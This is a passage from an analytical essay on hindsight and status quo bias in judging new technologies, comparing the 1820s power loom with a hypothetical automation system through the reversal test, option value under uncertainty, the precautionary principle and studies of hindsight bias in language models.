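Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the study with 396 Americans. The average rating was 1.15 with the earlier date and 1.04 with the later one, a difference in the expected direction that could easily be due to chance (*d* = 0.10, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30). Seventy participants had already heard of aerogel and may not have believed the date, but excluding them, along with those who misremembered it, barely changed the result. Wu calls this a failure to replicate, but the interval includes the original 0.25, and the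 study had just under 200 people per group, when about 250 are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. The effect may well exist but is probably small.

The result may also have little to do with birth. Someone who reads 1965 instead of 1995 learns that aerogel is thirty years older, so longevity bias could explain the result, as could the reasonable thought that any serious harm would have been discovered by now. Smiley and Fisher checked whether people prefer older technology. Older participants saw earlier dates, so if people do, older participants should have given higher ratings. In Wu's reanalysis of the original data, ratings among people who read that aerogel predated them didn't rise with age and, if anything, fell slightly. But older people could be less keen on technology in general, which could hide a preference for old inventions. In the same reanalysis,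 the difference in ratings between the two dates is about half a point for a 20-year-old and disappears by age 60, but this trend could also be chance.

The other three studies used more than 60 real technologies, Fisher told Nautilus. In one, according to Klement on Investing's *Good old times, innovation edition*, 804 Americans rated inventions such as the microwave oven (1955), the disposable camera (1986) and the Xbox 360 (2005). They saw each invention's date and a link to its Wikipedia entry. People's age at the time of an invention strongly predicted how they rated it. The older they had been, the worse they thought its effect on society was. Fisher says ratings declined gradually with that age, rather than dropping suddenly for everything invented after a person's birth.

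A gradual slope is harder to interpret than the aerogel result. Age at invention is the year of invention minus the year of birth. If older people are less keen on technology in general, and recent inventions are less useful or more harmful than earlier ones, ratings will fall steadily as age at invention rises, even if nobody cares about the status quo. Some of the inventions, such as the Tamagotchi, are also obsolete, so they are hardly part of anyone's status quo.

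Smiley and Fisher also found that people's evaluations of technology varied with how much they generally rely on the status quo when making decisions. This is further evidence that the status quo matters, because there would be no obvious reason for it if the pattern came only from the quality of recent inventions. But it is a correlation, and people who rely on the status quo may differ from others in many ways.

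Everyone alive today was born after the power loom and before the consortium's system, so any effect of birth date would push them all towards hindsight asymmetry. A language model has no birth date, but it could pick up the same preference from modern writers, who all grew up with factories. The aerogel result suggests that this effect is too weak to turn approval into rejection by itself. But aerogel didn't ruin anyone's trade, and people might defend existing arrangements more strongly when a new technology threatens their livelihoods.

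### The reversal test

A preference for what exists is not always a mistake. Bostrom and Ord give the example of students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, which might only mean that they had become fond of it. Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to find out whether a judgment about what is best for everyone contains a mistake. They applied it to a safe method of raising human intelligence, but they say it can be used for any quantity that can go up or down.

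Suppose machines now do 60 per cent of the work in a country's factories, and the consortium's proposed system would raise that to 70. If someone judges that the consequences would be bad overall, we can ask them whether it would be better for people to take back enough work to lower the share to 50 per cent. If they say yes, their view is consistent, and nothing suggests status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test in this way, because he objects to genetic enhancement and also seems to want parents to have less control over their children's traits than they have now.

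If the person thinks both changes would be bad, they have to explain why 60 per cent is better than the levels on either side. Few of the many possible levels can be better than those on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the country happened to be at one of them. If the person can't give a good reason, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. The suspicion is stronger if the person would have defended 50 per cent when machines did that much, and would defend 70 per cent after getting used to it.

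The test can also be used on past technologies. Some people oppose a new technology because the rich would get it first. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read while only elites had access to education. Anyone who says no needs to explain why unequal access was tolerable for literacy but is a reason to refuse the new technology.

Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, because the ideal level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Industrialisation was a very large change. They also say the test may be less able to change opinions about economic policy, perhaps because people have more experience of such questions and are less biased about them. A disruptive technology also changes many things besides the share of work that machines do. Two countries with the same level of automation may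 treat displaced workers very differently, and someone could reject the consortium's plan because it lacks compensation, without thinking that 60 per cent is ideal.

### Reasons to stay where we are

Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may already have found the best size for the human heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have removed much worse ratios. They reject this argument for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna and evolution favours reproduction over happiness. A defender of present technology could similarly argue that schools, laws and working hours have adjusted to current machines over generations. Fisher suggests something similar when he says that status quo thinking lets time sort out what is worth keeping. But by 1820 hand weaving had been around for centuries, and the households and villages that lived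 by it had adjusted to it, so this argument would have been at least as strong against the looms as it is against the consortium.

Change also has costs. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch, because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that for increasing intelligence, such costs would be paid once, while the benefits would be permanent. That reply is less reassuring when a trade is ruined, because the loss can last for the rest of a person's working life. The weavers bore such losses in full, so anyone who thinks these losses justify refusing the consortium should also count them against allowing the looms.

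Fairness is a related reason why both changes might be bad, even if 60 per cent is not ideal. Someone who spends years learning a trade, or borrows to buy equipment for it, has made reasonable plans around present arrangements, and a change in either direction can upset them. A cut to 50 per cent would hurt people who had trained to run the machines, and a rise to 70 would hurt people whose work the machines took. But handloom weavers had made plans too, and their claim on fairness was at least as strong. Fairness may also require only notice and compensation, which a government can provide without refusing the technology.

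### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to account for the drawbacks of making a change. They imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage and can't be removed. A new gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and they assume everyone would want it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would also have been a good idea without the poison, since the result is the same.

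The same steps work for the consortium's system. Suppose a fungus gets into the country's machines and cuts the output of an hour's work from 100 units to 80. Nobody can get rid of it, but the new system would raise output by a quarter, back to 100. Most people would probably want the government to allow the system. Thirty years later the fungus dies out, and output is about to rise to 125. If the government shouldn't spread the fungus again to keep output at 100, then on Bostrom and Ord's reasoning there is a strong case for allowing the system today, when it would also raise output from 100 to 125.

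The argument's weak point is who bears the costs, and when. In the fungus story, the system ruins the skilled trade when the whole country would otherwise become poorer. By the time the fungus dies out, the workers who lost that trade have retired or found other jobs, and spreading the fungus again wouldn't give them back their old lives. Today the trade still exists, and its members could still lose their livelihoods. Someone could therefore refuse to spread the fungus and also refuse the consortium, without contradiction. Bostrom and Ord consider a milder difference of this kind for intelligence, that people might already have got used to the therapy, and doubt that it would matter much. With a disruptive technology, the harm to people during the transition may be the largest cost.

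The same point applies to industrialisation. Closing the factories now would ruin millions of people and help none of the weavers, who died long ago. A survey that asks whether people would undo the Industrial Revolution therefore provides very little evidence about the original decision.

### Valuing what already exists

The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jacob Nebel defend a preference for existing things even when change involves no transition costs. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve particular valuable things as well as to increase the total amount of value. Someone who refuses to let a fine old building be torn down for a slightly better one hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because they value that particular building and the new one can't replace it. Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement can outweigh this reason, and he did not extend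 it to preserving injustice. Nebel argued in 2015 that a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational, so a preference for the status quo need not be an error.

If they are right, being at 60 per cent gives people a reason to stay there, and no coincidence is needed. Suppose that a rise to 70 would bring 8 units of ordinary benefit, but that a change in either direction would destroy existing things worth 10 units. The rise is worth 8 − 10 = −2, and a fall to 50, which also gives up 8 units of benefit, is worth −8 − 10 = −18. Suppose the country moves to 70 anyway, and after a generation people value what has developed at that level. Going back to 60 would also be worth −18, so they should stay at 70.

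Someone who reasons this way can keep the old technology and refuse the new one. But when the country was at 60, the move to 70 was worth −2, and later attachment to the result doesn't change that. If the figures for 1820 were similar, this person has to say that Britain was wrong to allow the looms, since the weavers' craft and way of life were existing things of value too. Transition costs and fairness work the same way, because each counts against change in either direction. These considerations can justify keeping what exists and refusing what is new, but they can't justify approving of the decision to allow the looms while refusing a proposal with the same gains and losses.

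Bostrom and Ord also discuss the view that we should count only benefits to people who will exist whatever we decide. This would exclude most of the gains from industrialisation, because they went to people who would probably never have been born without it. For the people of 1820, it would leave mainly the harm to the weavers and, on Allen's series, forty years in which real earnings barely rose. The view therefore counts heavily against the looms, although people alive today could still be glad of the decision to use them, because they owe their existence to it.

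To justify different verdicts, a critic of the consortium needs a reason that applies now and didn't apply in 1820. The gains may have been greater then, since higher output could do more good in a country with a life expectancy of about 40 than in one where it is about 80. If the ordinary benefit of the looms was 30 units and their cost was the same 10, they were worth allowing, while today's gain of 8 is not enough. But the consortium forecasts another doubling of lifespans, so the critic would have to show that the forecast is wrong or that such gains now matter less. If the critic showed either, the two technologies would no longer have similar costs and benefits, and the different verdicts would not be hindsight asymmetry.

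A difference in risk could also justify judging the two cases differently. Bostrom and Ord note that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits as well as harms, so it favours the status quo only when the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. A critic who refuses the consortium because of its risks has to argue that its worst outcomes are worse, or more likely, than anything a careful observer could have feared from the looms.

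## The argument that it is justified caution

A critic of the consortium could accept that its system would probably do more good than harm and still ask the government to wait. If the possible harm is permanent, and a few years of study would show whether it is coming, waiting can be better than approving the system now. The power loom no longer poses that choice, because two centuries of experience have answered most of the questions a delay could have answered. Someone could therefore approve of the factories but want to delay the consortium's system, and be applying the same rule to both, which is to adopt a technology unless waiting would teach enough to justify the delay.

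### When waiting beats a good bet

If a technology has a 0.8 chance of a gain worth 100 units and a 0.2 chance of a permanent loss worth 300, the expected value of adopting it now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = +20 units. If the only alternative is to refuse it forever, which is worth 0, a government should adopt it.

But the government could wait for one period while researchers find out which outcome to expect. Everything that happens a period later counts for a tenth less, so the gain shrinks to 90 and the loss to 270. The government would then adopt the technology only if researchers expect the gain, and otherwise it would lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, compared with 20 for adopting immediately.

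The answer changes if the government can withdraw a harmful technology at a loss of only 30. Adopting now is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. The answer also changes if the government learns nothing by waiting. It then faces the same gamble a period later, with gains and losses a tenth smaller, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than adopting now.

| Can the government undo adoption? | Does waiting reveal the truth? | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting |
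|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 | 72 |
| Yes, at a loss of 30 | Yes | 74 | 72 |
| No | No | 20 | 18 |

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for projects that would permanently damage the environment. Henry considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

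*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the comparison behind this result. A government that learns the truth before choosing can take the better option in each case, so its expected value is E[max(adopt, refuse)]. A government that must choose now gets only the better of the two averages, max(E[adopt], E[refuse]). Learning first can never be worth less, because the government could always ignore what it learns. In the example, waiting is worth 72 with learning and 18 without it, so the option value is 54.

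A person or a language model can recommend waiting without disliking risk. The judge in the example cares only about expected value and would take a fair bet.

Ignoring the option to wait can make a large difference to the verdict. If the choice is between adopting now and never, adopting is better when the chance of success is above 0.75. If waiting would reveal whether the technology will succeed, that threshold rises to about 0.97. Even a study that would catch only one harmful technology in twenty, with no false alarms, would make waiting worth 18 + 0.05 × 54 = 20.7, slightly more than adopting now. This result depends on the possible loss being so large that even a small chance of avoiding it justifies the delay.

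There is some evidence that people value waiting for this reason. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Their answers implied that they valued the chance to learn more for a year at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. In Sardinia, people who heard that researchers could learn more about a coastal wetland were willing to pay more for plans that avoided irreversible steps. But a study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. These cases show that people can reason this way about lakes and forests, but they don't show that opponents of new technologies do.

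### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the example, researchers discover the truth while nobody uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, consider cases where only use can reveal it. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to extract. Fisher and Hanemann accept that such cases strengthen the argument for some development, but they think these cases are unusual where the main uncertainty is environmental. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

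Even when people can learn a technology's effects only by using it, a government doesn't have to adopt it everywhere. Suppose the government introduces the technology from the example at a tenth of full scale and learns within a period whether it is good or harmful. If it is good, the government gains 10 now and 81 from adopting the other nine-tenths a period later. If it is harmful, the permanent loss is only 30. The trial is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8, compared with 20 for full adoption and 18 for waiting without learning anything. If researchers could learn the same thing without anyone using the technology, waiting would still be slightly better than the trial, at 72.

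Whether a government should slow down therefore depends on how people learn about the harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares learning through use with learning in a laboratory. The table shows how each changes the best rate of adoption in the first period, relative to no learning. An optimist is a regulator who would adopt the technology on current evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

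| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

The chance to learn can make a large difference. Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 3, and that the next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one. In Gans's model, a regulator who can't learn should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below a third. If full use would reveal the harm and the regulator could then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49 per cent, so even a fairly pessimistic regulator should try the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

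Gans thinks laboratories work well for testing drugs and building materials, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. Researchers might find in a trial that a new social media algorithm is harmless in the short term, but miss how it changes behaviour once everyone uses it. The harm to the weavers also came from widespread use. An engineer could have tested a power loom for years without discovering what 100,000 of them would do to wages. By waiting, a government could learn whether the consortium's machines are safe to be near, but it would learn much less about what happens to the trade they replace.

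The model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) supports long delays. It makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about a possible disaster as time passes, however widely they use the technology. In the paper's example, the estimated chance of disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. If years pass without trouble, the estimated chance of disaster falls, reaching about 3 per cent after 40 years.

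A planner who is indifferent to risk should then spread adoption over about 40 years if output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology and 2 per cent with the old one. If output grows by 3.8 per cent with the new technology, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more productive technology calls for more delay partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that its damage grows with its capabilities. They stress that nobody knows the right values for these figures and acknowledge that early use might help people learn.

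### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. People learn more as the technology spreads and as time passes, and some side effects may appear only after both. Scaling up quickly risks locking in harm, while going slowly delays the benefits.

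The firm in this model takes a larger share of the gains than of the harms, so it is willing to take more risk than society should. It may also know things about the technology that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit to deal with both problems. The regulator uses the public evidence to work out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in control. The firm can go slower than that but not faster, and the limit rises as the evidence allows.

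They prove that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive cap, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours risk. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator couldn't do better than choose the pace directly. If the firm stays below the cap, its reason to hold back must outweigh its own taste for risk, and a reason that strong also justifies holding back for society's sake. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

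The model shows that caution can take a form between approval and a ban, and that a cautious policy should loosen when the news is good. The proof concerns only the form of a good policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the cap, and who should set it, to democratic debate. The model also doesn't show that a government should slow any particular technology.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a simpler policy with the same feature. Under this policy, a regulator first chooses between releasing an AI system at once and testing it in a restricted setting. If the regulator tests the system, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

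Going slowly can also give people time to reduce the harm, though this helps only if they use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a bad technology can become a good one as laws and safety measures catch up. For the consortium, that could mean retraining workers or setting up a compensation fund before the machines arrive.

### Delay is different from refusal

Permanent refusal is the worst choice in the original example, worth 0 compared with 20 for adopting now and 72 for waiting. The OECD makes the same point about a forest that a government could either preserve or clear for farming. Clearing the forest later is worth 140. Preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. A government that waits can make the right choice in either case, so waiting is better than promising to preserve the forest forever.

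Arrow and Fisher thought an irreversible project could still be worth doing. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, they say only that irreversibility reduces the benefits, which planners should then weigh against the costs as usual. Refusing a technology permanently makes sense only if current evidence suggests it would do more harm than good and nothing people could learn at a reasonable cost would change that.

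Waiting should therefore end at some point. Once researchers know the technology is good, another period of delay reduces the gain from 90 to 81. If they are learning nothing, each extra period takes another tenth off the value of the original gamble. Someone who asks for repeated delays should be able to say what they expect to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites earlier research with a similar warning that a delayed decision is a real option only if the firm can still act later, has limited its losses in the meantime and will face a genuine choice.

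A critic who asks for a delay also has an answer to the reversal test. A country that stays at 60 per cent can still move to 70 later, but if it moves to 70 now, it may not be able to return to 60.

The distinction also affects how to interpret people's answers. If a survey offers only "allow" and "reject", someone who wants to test the consortium's system first will probably choose "reject". If the same person calls the Industrial Revolution "worth it", their answers will look like hindsight asymmetry, even though they meant "not yet". A language model limited to the same two answers could give the same misleading result.

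### The same rule in 1820

If a minister in 1820 had faced the odds in the original example, waiting would have been the best choice, however well the looms turned out. A judge who cites option value as a reason to delay the consortium may therefore have to say that allowing the looms was a gamble, even though it turned out well. Many people who are proud of the Industrial Revolution might find that uncomfortable.

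A judge who wants to defend the decision as well as the result could argue that the worst possible outcome of adopting the looms was less severe. If the permanent loss is below 40 instead of 300, and the other figures stay the same, adopting at once beats waiting. A careful observer in 1820 might have feared ruined trades, hunger and riots, but had little reason to fear that looms would destroy the country. Whether the consortium's system could do anything worse depends on what kind of system it is.

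It may also matter that mill owners installed the looms one mill at a time, which in effect gave the country a trial. But a trial is valuable because the government can stop if it goes badly. In the example, the trial would be worth only 18.2 instead of 66.8 if the government would adopt the other nine-tenths whatever happened. Parliament had plenty of evidence of the weavers' distress and did little about it, so it is hard to credit the decision with the benefits of a trial.

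Adopting the looms is easier to defend if waiting would have taught people very little. Ricardo changed his mind about machinery after weavers were already suffering, and no experiment in 1820 could have shown what would happen to wages over the next forty years. If people could learn the looms' effects only by using them, adopting them was better than waiting idly. The same argument applies to the consortium's new system, whose effects on jobs would be just as hard to discover in advance. A judge who accepts the argument for the looms should want at least a trial of the new system.

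Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, contains an early version of the case for caution. Its narrator reproduces a treatise whose author fears none of the existing machines, which by then included the power loom. He fears only the speed at which they are becoming something else, and wants people to check their progress while they still can. Like a critic of the consortium today, he accepts past machines and objects to the next ones. If people in every generation make this argument while accepting whatever has already arrived, status quo bias is a likelier explanation than caution.

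Hindsight can also make caution look worse than it was. In a 2023 letter, some public figures called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, say that "with the benefit of hindsight" this seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They acknowledge that this judgment relies on knowing what happened later. If the chance of serious harm was 20%, a reasonable warning would still look unnecessary four times out of five. Judging the letter by what was known in 2023 would depend partly on whether six months seemed likely to teach people enough.

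### Forgotten failures and blocked technologies

People often defend a new technology by pointing out that earlier ones caused similar fears and turned out well. How much this proves depends on which technologies they count. A list of great disruptions will probably include the printing press, the steam engine and electricity. It is less likely to include leaded petrol, which was widely used and poisoned people for decades before governments banned it. People tend to remember it as a scandal rather than as a disruptive technology.

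Leaving out failures makes the odds look better than they were. Suppose that 100 technologies each had the odds in the original example, and that 80 succeeded and 20 did permanent harm. If people remember all the successes but only two of the failures, the success rate seems to be 80 out of 82, or about 98 per cent. That is just above the 97 per cent at which adopting immediately becomes better than waiting, but at the true rate of 80 per cent, waiting is much better. The figures are invented, and people may forget fewer failures than this, but forgetting failures always makes new technologies look safer than they are.

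If an earlier technology had destroyed civilisation, no one would be writing its history. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that their society survived, even if the risk was considerable. This makes an unbroken record of survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though it may still count for something, since survivors are more likely to exist if the risk was low. The problem applies only to harms so large that no one is left to record them, which was not true of the ruin of the weavers' trade.

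The case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which include one on leaded petrol, help to correct the usual list. Most of them are false negatives, in which nobody took preventive action despite early warnings, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Critics of precaution worry that governments will regulate risks that are minor or don't exist, but scientists' early alarms about new technologies are rarely false, according to BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'*, a news report on the agency's findings.

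That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a collection of technologies that proved harmful can show that people ignored good warnings but not how often warnings are right. False alarms are also hard to count, because when a government blocks a technology, people don't find out whether it would have been safe.

The benefits lost when a technology is blocked are also hard to see. Doctors could examine the victims of leaded petrol, but nobody can identify the people whom a rejected medicine or machine would have saved. If a government refused ten technologies with the odds in the original example, it gave up an expected 200 units of value, and historians would find no record of the loss. Forgetting failed technologies makes people too optimistic about the odds of success, while overlooking the benefits of blocked ones makes them underestimate the harm of refusal. These biases affect different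 judgments, so pointing to one doesn't cancel out the other.

The speed at which technologies now spread may justify more caution than in 1820. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, summarises the agency's view that people adopt technologies faster than before, often worldwide, so harm can spread before anyone recognises it. When a technology spreads slowly, people have time to learn from the places that adopted it first. If every country adopts the consortium's system within a few years, people will not have that time unless a government deliberately delays adoption. The agency's collection also includes five cases that show the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings.

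The looms may have effects that are still unknown. Many of the factories ran on coal, and burning it contributed to climate change, which no minister in 1820 was considering. Industrialisation could still have been worth that harm, but its effects became clear only gradually over two hundred years. Someone who approves of a past technology because its risks are over should therefore check that assumption.

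### Objections to precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. Sunstein (2003) gives its catchphrase as "better safe than sorry". Weaker versions require only that people not use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this rule to threats of serious or irreversible damage and supports cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require innovators to show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it.

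The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the stronger versions, calls the weak version sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He objects to the strong version because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. The consortium's system may ruin a trade if the government allows it, but if the government refuses, people who could have lived much longer may go on dying at 80. A principle that forbids any action without proof of safety would forbid both choices, so the government can't use it to decide.

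A defender of option value can accept all of this. In the example, delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90, and waiting is the better choice only because 72 is still more than 20. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) himself argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. The remaining disagreement is about how much they should give up.

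Caution could do great harm if people die while the government waits, and their deaths would be as permanent a loss as a ruined trade. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only moves forward, so calling a harm irreversible doesn't by itself justify precaution. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where governments that act early may spend money they can never recover, and governments that wait may allow warming they can never undo.

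The arithmetic can include this loss too. If waiting causes an additional permanent loss of 30, its value falls from 72 to 42, and the government should still wait. If the loss is 60, the value falls to 12, and the government should adopt the technology now. The two choices are equal at a loss of 52. Delaying a vaccine during an epidemic could easily cause a greater loss than that, because many people die in each month of delay. The consortium's case is less urgent if its system follows the British pattern, in which average pay barely rose for forty years. But a ten-year delay might still leave each later generation ten years behind, with shorter lives as a result.

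*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on these trade-offs, points out that delay often reduces the benefits gradually but sometimes removes the opportunity permanently. A country that waits while others adopt the consortium's system could lose its export industries, but it could also learn from their mistakes without exposing its own workers to them. This works only if some countries go ahead, because some lessons can be learned only by using the system.

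A harder problem is that nobody knows the real odds for a new technology. The example assumes a 0.2 chance of losing 300, but both figures may be guesses. The OECD replies that waiting can still be useful because people may learn more about the odds. But a critic could then recommend waiting for almost any technology by imagining a disaster large enough, even at a tiny probability, to outweigh the benefits lost through delay. A critic could have made the same argument against the looms in 1820, when nobody could rule out famine or revolution.

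## Can models set aside what they know happened?

To judge the power loom as it looked in 1820, a person has to ignore everything that has happened since, and people are bad at this. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore the outcome of even an obscure war they had just read about. A language model is trained on far more text about industrialisation than any student has read, so if knowing the outcome affects its judgments too, that could explain why it approves of the looms. Researchers have tested models on legal stories, market forecasts and refund requests, none of which involved approving a technology, so applying the results to the looms is an inference.

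### Judging a decision after reading its ending

Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a pedestrian while the other gets home safely. People tend to blame the first driver more, partly because the accident makes the danger seem greater in retrospect. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a test of GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which were then among the best models available.

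The materials came from a study of people by Kneer and Skoczeń. Each model received a story about risky conduct and estimated how likely the conduct was to end badly. It then received the ending, which was either bad or neutral, and estimated the probability again. It also rated how much reason the person had to expect harm, and how reckless, negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment the person was.

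The bad ending raised people's ratings on most of these questions, with *d* reaching at most 0.83. It raised all six ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, with *d* between 1.43 and 5.97. The models' ratings shifted even though their earlier estimates were still in the conversation. Part of the contrast with people, perhaps much of it, arises because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, which makes *d* larger for the same gap in ratings. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers out of 100, so its results are weak evidence.

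In a second version, each model saw both endings before rating either. This greatly reduces the bias in people, and it also did so in GPT-4. Its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings, and it put the probability of harm at 50 per cent for both in all 99 usable trials. However, it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. Claude 2.1 showed less bias on some questions but more on blame and punishment. Most of the effects grew in Llama 2.

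The bias was strong when models saw only one ending, as they do when someone asks a chatbot about the Industrial Revolution. But the stories compare a bad ending with a neutral one, so, like the surgery experiments with people, they can't show how much more favorable a success makes a verdict. The four models are also several generations old.

### What a date adds

The prompts for the legal stories included the ending, but a model asked about the looms already has the ending in its training text, and a date may be enough to bring it into the answer. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 258 monthly snapshots of the American economy, from January 2005 to June 2026. Each snapshot contains only figures that statisticians had published by that month, without later revisions. The model reads a snapshot and writes eight short hypotheses about the market, each with a direction.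 Jia counts how many are bearish, meaning they predict a fall.

Jia prepared each snapshot in four versions:

- Revealed: the snapshot includes its date and other context that could identify the period.
- Masked: Jia removes the date and the identifying context.
- Date-only: Jia puts the date back into the masked version and changes nothing else.
- Wrong date: the true figures carry a date 66 months away from the real one.

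The analysis compares 11 crisis months, drawn from the crash of 2008, the start of the pandemic and the market fall of 2022, with 36 months from three calm years. Suppose that without a date, 40 per cent of a model's hypotheses are bearish in crisis months and 30 per cent in calm ones. With the date, 65 per cent are bearish in crisis months and still 30 per cent in calm ones. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, so the date effect is 25 points. Since the economic figures are the same in both versions, the extra pessimism must come from what the model associates with the date.

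The false dates show whether a model's forecasts follow the figures or the date label. Jia sorts the same forecasts into crisis and calm months twice, once by the false date and once by the true one. The false-date effect is the difference between the crisis-calm gaps in the two sortings. If the gap is larger under the false dates, the model has applied information about 2008 to figures from another year.

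| Models' generation | Clear date effect | Size where clear | Clear false-date effect | Size where clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 of 6 | 14.4 to 33.2 points | 6 of 6 | 16.1 to 45.0 points |
| 2025 | 4 of 5 | 16.7 to 41.6 points | 4 of 5 | 24.2 to 49.5 points |
| 2024 | 0 of 3 | None | 0 of 2 | None |

The table omits results that Jia couldn't measure because some small models often failed to answer in the required format. When the month fell after a model's knowledge cutoff, adding the date changed the share of bearish forecasts by no more than about 7 percentage points in either direction. This would be expected if the effect depends on training data about the period.

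The result for 2024 is weaker than it looks because the smaller models from that year did no better than chance when Jia asked them what the market had done after a given date. They may have had little knowledge of those periods to use. The evidence that older models lacked the effect therefore comes mainly from Llama 3.1 70B. It recalled the market's direction correctly for 68 per cent of months, yet the date didn't make its forecasts more bearish in the crises, so a model can evidently have knowledge of a period without using it.

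Jia doesn't know why newer models do use it. The effect appears in a 2026 model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time and is absent from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size isn't the reason. The cause may be a change in training methods or the newer text the models were trained on. Of the 12 models whose knowledge Jia could date, the effect appeared in all those that knew about events in May 2024 or later and in none of the others.

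It is also unclear how much of the effect is strictly hindsight. An investor in November 2008 who saw that month's economic figures would also have read about failing banks, and could have been bearish without knowing anything about 2009. Jia acknowledges that the models may be drawing on knowledge of the period without using knowledge of what happened next. The same ambiguity would arise with a question about 1820, because the date could lead a model to draw on the weavers' petitions, which belong in an ex ante judgment, or on the wages of 1900, which don't.

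A smaller test on government bonds, with 65 dates and three models, produced a date effect in all three, ranging from 20.6 to 63.2 points. Both tests measure market forecasts. They don't show whether a model that gives more pessimistic forecasts for shares when the date is October 2008 would also judge looms more favourably when the date is 1820.

Leaving out the date wouldn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.5 identified the correct year for virtually all of the undated snapshots of economic statistics from before 2025, and three other models did so for about 95 per cent. If economic statistics are enough to identify a year, a description of a machine that ruined hand weavers will probably identify the power loom. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other identifying context widened the gap by 19.4 points, compared with 14.4 for the date.

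The numerical precision at which a model runs can also affect the results. Jia tested Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of precision. Its date effect was 19.3 points at the study's standard setting and 5.6 points at the highest precision, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The false-date effect persisted at both settings. A result for a named model may therefore not apply to every version people use.

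### Date labels on the same text

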